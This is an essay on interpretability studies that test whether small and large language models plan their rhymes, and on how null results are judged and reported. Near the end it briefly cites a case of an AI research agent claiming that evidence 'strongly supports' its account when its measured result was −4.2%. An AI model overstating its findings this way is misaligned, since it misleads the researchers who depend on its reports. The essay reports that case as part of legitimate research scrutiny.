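Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-trained version the carrot couplet from the Haiku study. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." At each step of this line, they searched for a feature that both encoded a later word and influenced the words leading up to it, but found none. They then examined the roughly 26,000 active features that account for most of the model's prediction of "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to words of compulsion such as "must". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The team's working hypothesis is that cues about sound and theme combine late to select the rhyme.

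The same procedure labelled 13 of the 60 programs as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing the index "1" near the end of the instruction. A feature for "1" was active on the word "sorted", eleven tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

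The version without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If these labels were meaningless, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so they seem to mark a real difference between the tasks. But the planning tasks could be harder for some reason other than needing planning.

The location of some features is a reason for doubt. In the sorting task, the earliest one is in the first layer. In a task that needs a formula containing (n + 2), the earliest feature for the "2" is also in the first layer, on the word "find" near the start of the prompt, 162 tokens before the step where the researchers measured its effect. A first-layer feature mostly reflects the word at its position, because the model has barely used any context yet, and the word "find" does not contain a decision to write "2". Subtracting a feature there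 probably changes how the model interprets the task, which would change the program it writes whether or not it plans.

Nainani and colleagues also mention features that met both criteria even though only one of the ten words those features promoted most appeared later, and the other words seemed unrelated to the task. Subtracting random features at the same strength would show how often the procedure finds planning by chance. That rate also affects how to interpret the couplet result, because the cases of planning in code are the main evidence that the procedure could have detected a planned rhyme.

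### Six failures and a seventh attempt

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect rhymes in the version of Gemma 2 2B without instruction training. "Prolepsis" is his term for an early commitment that later layers do not correct. His prompts were four-line poems missing the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage".

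Jacopin tried six methods to make the model produce a chosen new rhyme, and all of them failed. Four strengthened features selected by how active they were, how closely they resembled the target word, or both. The fifth added the average difference between poems with different rhymes, and it never succeeded in 2,520 trials. The sixth replaced the whole activation at the last position with one from another poem, which made the model's original word much less likely but didn't produce the new one. Adding average differences did work on facts, where it could change "Paris" to "Berlin". Jacopin therefore concluded that planning is invisible without transcoders.

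In the seventh attempt, he compared every transcoder feature with the model's vocabulary and grouped the clearest ones by the rhyme of the word they promote. He then suppressed the features for "-out" and added one for "around". The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when he intervened at the last position before the missing word.

The comparison with the first six methods is unfair because they were judged by a different measure. They counted as successful only if the target became the model's most likely next word. Jacopin judged the seventh by how much the target's probability rose, and counted a rise to 0.48 as a strong effect even if another word remained more likely. Some of the earlier methods might have scored above zero on that measure. The conclusion about transcoders also conflicts with *What's the plan?*, which used average differences to redirect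 rhymes in 23 models, though at an earlier position in the poem.

The 2026 paper on prolepsis also likens its Gemma results to those from Haiku, but the 70% it cites for each model measures something different. In Haiku, 70% of lines ended in the injected word. In Gemma, the effect was largest at the last position, however small it was, in 70% of 136 combinations of poem and target. The injected word reached a probability of 10% in only nine of those combinations.

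### The correction

Haiku's apparent planning site is the line break, several words before the rhyme, while the position where steering works in Gemma is right next to the rhyme. Jacopin mentioned this difference in his first paper but treated it as a matter of distance, and the paper's abstract describes the two results as having "identical geometry". In his follow-up of September 2026, he treats the difference as decisive, because steering right next to a word can promote that word even in a model that has no plan.

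He also found a mistake in his earlier analysis, which had read the transcoder's features from the wrong point inside each layer. Three rhyme features had appeared active at the last position, with values up to 0.98, but all three were exactly zero when read from the correct point. Suppressing them had therefore only pushed the output away from the natural rhyme, without removing a plan.

The follow-up covers Gemma 2 2B and three smaller models. If a model stores the coming rhyme at the line break, features for that rhyme should be more common there than in the middle of a line, but they were not. In Gemma, they made up none of the active features at line breaks and 0.28% of those at the mid-line positions used for comparison.

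Jacopin then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. In one set of Gemma experiments, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line's ending seldom rhymed with it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymes with "about". Steering raised the number of endings that rhymed with the injected word from 21 to 38 in 720 lines, but a line that starts with "around" and repeats it at the end also counts towards that total. When he excluded lines in which the injected word appeared before the end, the number fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it.

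In his last experiment, he transferred the whole state of the line break between nearly identical poems, which requires no features. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the transfer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The state of the line break differed between the two poems, so it contained some information about the word before it, but the model did not use that information for the rhyme.

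An earlier version of the follow-up presented improvisation as a finding. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed the verdict to "not recovered", meaning none of his tests had found a plan at the line break. This wording is more accurate because a plan could be somewhere else.

### Does steering the rhyme word change a plan or the prompt?

The broadest claim about small models comes from *What’s the plan?*, which calls implicit planning a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters. The team used Claude models to write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight". They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines from each family and steered with the difference:

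steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token of a new opening line and had the model complete the couplet. For each model and pair of rhymes, they kept the layer and position that worked best. Adding the vector at the last word of the opening line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes, except in the models that rhymed worst.

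Even a model that only improvises has to read that word to match its sound, so we would expect steering there to work, just as editing the prompt would. Steering there also worked mainly in the lower layers, which fits a change in how the model reads the word. Success at the line break would be harder to explain this way, but steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

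The better evidence comes from the words in the second line before the rhyme. When the models had to finish that line without seeing the first, they restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to their original one. Editing the prompt can't explain this by itself, because the model must also have chosen words that suit the rhyme. But the steering adds little to the argument, since lines written without it already show the same effect.

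Those suitable words may come very late in the line. In four couplets the team examined, two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B accounted for 59–93% of the effect of steering on the next word. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. A model that writes "in a golden" and then "light" can pass the test without having composed the whole line around "light".

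A smaller experiment separates a planned answer from its grammar more clearly. Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt in which there were 7 keys but 4 were lost, and had to continue "Now there". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead put "is" into the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But this was one of the best examples. Over the whole test set, steering in one direction changed the verb in 53% of answers but never the number, and steering in the other direction changed each in about 9%.

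It isn't clear how far any of this applies to Gemma 2 2B. The team's list of planned models, on the funding site Manifund, includes Gemma 2 only at 9 and 27 billion parameters. When Jacopin tried the steering method on the 2B model, it rhymed 20 percentage points more often, while Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60% to 30%. He attributes part of the inconsistency to scale, because the same multiplier steers some models much more strongly than others. But he steered at a fixed layer, four fifths of the way through each network, whereas the original team chose the best layer for each model, so his trial neither confirms nor contradicts theirs.

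The main tests on Gemma 2 2B differed in both the place of the intervention and the standard of success:

| Test | Place of intervention | Standard of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues, couplet | Positions before the word being predicted | A feature encodes a later word and changes the words before it | None found |
| Nainani and colleagues, 60 programs | The same | The same | 13 planning, 11 improvisation, 36 without a verdict |
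| Jacopin, first six methods | Last position before the rhyme | The target becomes the most likely word | Never |
| Jacopin, seventh method | Each position in turn | The target becomes more likely | Strongest clear effects next to the rhyme |
| Jacopin, follow-up | Line break | The whole line ends in the other poem's rhyme | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the transfer |

### What makes a null result strong

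How much a null result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the test was to succeed. Suppose a test detects planning with probability d if a model plans, and gives a false alarm with probability f if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a null result changes the odds that the model plans as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

With d at 0.95 and f at 0.05, a failed search cuts the odds to a nineteenth of what they were. If d and f are equal, the odds stay the same whatever the search finds.

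The Haiku study gives a rough idea of d for tests that rely on features. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of their poems, in the model with the best evidence of planning. If a similar test has a d of 0.5 and no false alarms, failing to find planning in one couplet only halves the odds that the model plans. Seven failures would divide the odds by 128 if each poem were an independent test. But if the dictionary lacks the right features, all seven tests would fail for that reason, and the last six failures would add almost no evidence.

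False alarms are common enough to matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish. It warns that probes, sparse dictionaries and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Jacopin checked for this by repeating his seventh method on Gemma with random or shuffled weights. The target's probability rose by a factor of at most 99, compared with about ten million in the trained model.

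The best way to raise confidence in d is a positive control, a case where the test should succeed. His transfer experiment has good negative controls, where the rhyme should stay the same. Replacing an activation with itself changed nothing, and neither did a transfer at a position where the two poems were identical. A transfer from a poem with the same rhyme had no significant effect. These controls show that the method doesn't change rhymes by accident, but not that it can change one when it should. Transferring the last word of the third line in the same poems would be a natural positive control, since that word sets the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, a similar transfer at the line break did change the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, which gives some reassurance that the method can work.

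Tests that use features also depend on how researchers find them. The Haiku team traced features back from a word the model had produced. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which favours those that act just before a word appears. His largest dictionary had 2.5 million features, while Haiku's had 30 million. In his first paper, Jacopin searched that dictionary for features specific to programming or cooking and found none. The apparent matches were ordinary English words, such as "long" in the sense of duration and "stock" in the sense of shares. Failing to find a planned program with this dictionary would therefore be very weak evidence about Gemma. Nainani and colleagues had a different problem, because they applied a dictionary from the base model to its instruction-tuned version.

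A model also has to be able to do a task before anyone can study how it does it. In Jacopin's tests, Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single opening line, but it rhymed 78% of the time when he put another couplet before that line. The transfer experiment needed poems in which the third line introduces a new rhyme, and Gemma rhymed only 20–42% of the time on those. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed at most 8% of the time, so he left it out. Including it would have added many failures that gave almost no information about planning.

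A report of a null result should give the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. The transfer experiment could detect a change of rhyme in 1.4% of lines, so its null result rules out anything close to the 70% reported for steering in Haiku. An earlier version of the line-break steering experiment, with one poem and 20 lines per condition, could not have detected a rate below 40%. The larger sample of 1,260 lines comes from only seven pairings of poems, so it measures the effect on those poems precisely but is weaker evidence about others.

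One experiment in the first paper used too few samples to support its conclusion. Jacopin had Gemma write ten couplets while it skipped layers 22 to 25, and none of them rhymed. He took this as evidence that the model needs those layers to commit to a rhyme. But the intact model had rhymed in only two of ten, and a result of zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to rhyme from one whose ability is unchanged.

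Whether a model is large enough to test a claim about planning depends on the claim. A good null result in a 2-billion-parameter model is evidence against planning as a universal mechanism, at least in the form of a plan at the line break. It is very weak evidence against planning in Haiku, and Jacopin says that his results have no bearing on that model. Hanna and Ameisen found that preparation grows with model size, which is another reason not to generalise from small models to larger ones.

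By these standards, the transfer experiment is a strong null result about one site in one small model. The couplet result from Nainani and colleagues is much weaker because it depends on a single poem and on a set of features that may not include the relevant ones. Researchers could test both conclusions by applying the transfer method to the couplets where the feature search failed.

### How often Haiku plans

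Even the best-known positive result has no clear success rate. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems, and they suggest that their transcoder may have missed some of the features or that Haiku may not always plan. We cannot tell from the figure alone whether the true rate is higher than half or Haiku often improvises.

The 70% success rate over 25 poems measures how often an injected word takes over the end of the line. A model could be easy to steer this way but seldom plan without an injected word. The sample is also small. If each poem counts as one trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 84%.

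Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as successes and as "undoubtedly a biased sample", because their tools work better on some prompts than on others. Such a sample can show that a mechanism exists. To estimate how often the model uses it, they would need to choose poems in advance and report every one, including those where the graph was unreadable.

### Negative findings under positive titles

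Many null results appear in papers whose title or abstract reports planning. Hanna and Ameisen's title says that planning emerges with scale, but they found little sign of it in couplets. The summary of Cruz's chess study mentions information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but the lack of an effect for the opponent's moves appears only in the results.

The mechanism that *What's the plan?* calls universal in its abstract is the kind that responds to steering at the end of the first line. The results, but not the abstract, show that the line break matters much in only two of the model sizes tested. An appendix describes a further limit. Steering towards one particular word, "night" or "light", instead of a whole rhyme family changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and at most 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The team concludes that planning for a specific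 word may emerge only in larger models. This qualification is important because the original claim about Haiku concerned specific words.

On the project's Manifund page, the team said their goal was to provide evidence that language models plan implicitly in poetry, and that they intended to run the same experiments for specific words as for rhyme families. The rhyme families became the paper's main results, and the appendix documents one of the word experiments. This isn't improper, since the team included the weak results in the paper and explained what they mean. But someone who counted findings from abstracts would miss the weak results.

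Nainani and colleagues do report a negative finding in their abstract, which says that planning is not universal and that Gemma improvised the couplet. But the abstract doesn't mention that the procedure reached no verdict on most of the 60 programs, so a reader could easily assume that it had sorted them all into planning and improvisation.

Sometimes a report's evidence contradicts its conclusion. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that reruns interpretability experiments and checks the reports that AI research agents wrote about them. One agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its account of how a model identified the recipient in a sentence, although the measured performance of the proposed circuit was −4.2%. Similar checks could also be useful for papers by people, which may include a null result in a table but leave it out of the abstract.

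### Whether anyone has counted

There seems to be no published count of how often searches for internal planning fail. Evidence on machine learning more widely is also thin. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because these take time to write up and attract few citations, reviewers reject them, and funders prefer successes. These reasons are plausible, but the paper supports them with studies of science in general rather than a count from AI.

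*Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) surveyed participants in language-processing competitions, and 70% said that they tended to report positive rather than negative results. Some commented that negative results make publication harder. These are self-reports from a field where a negative result usually means that a system scored badly. Interpretability researchers may behave differently, since the failure of a proposed mechanism can be interesting in itself.

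Counting how often negative results are reported would first require a definition. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a negative result as one that cannot reject the usual null hypothesis. This suits a comparison between two systems, where the null hypothesis is that the new one is no better. It is harder to apply to planning, because a single paper may test for an early representation, an effect on the later word and an effect on the words in between, and get a different answer each time. Counting papers would then give a very different rate from counting tests.

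Seven papers illustrate the difficulty of counting null results: those by Lindsey and colleagues, by Hanna and Ameisen, and by Nainani and colleagues, along with *What's the plan?*, *Where's the Plan?* and two by Jacopin. All seven changed a language model's activations to test whether it plans its rhymes. They all contain at least one null result if that means any test or poem in which planning, or one of its parts, failed to appear, but hardly any qualify if it means a paper whose main conclusion is that the model does not plan. Neither count gives a failure rate, because the papers were grouped partly for their bearing on null results and are not a sample of the field.

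Negative results can attract attention when they challenge a common belief. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the failure of next-token prediction in their title, and other teams responded with a series of experiments. By contrast, p.b.'s evidence against search in chess and Maar's evidence against simple rules in OthelloGPT were both posted on LessWrong. Forums make it easy to publish incomplete or unwelcome results, but a survey of journals and conferences would miss them. No survey can find projects that people abandoned without writing anything.

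Other sciences have tried to deal with this by making researchers commit to their plans earlier. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out research, lists preregistration, trial registries and registered reports among the remedies. With preregistration, researchers write down their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. With a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. The paper adds a newer concern, that AI systems learn from the published literature and so learn little from failures nobody recorded.

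Jacopin's follow-up shows how preregistration can work in research on planning. He fixed his criteria before the main experiments and printed them in an appendix. When he later recounted the rhymes to exclude repetitions of the injected word, he labelled the recount as exploratory and gave the original figures beside it. One of his criteria was badly chosen. He had predicted that random features would raise the target's probability less than tenfold, but for common words such as "that" they often raised it by more, from near zero. He replaced the criterion with a limit on the probability itself and reported the change, so readers can see that the original prediction failed in two of the three cases he tested.
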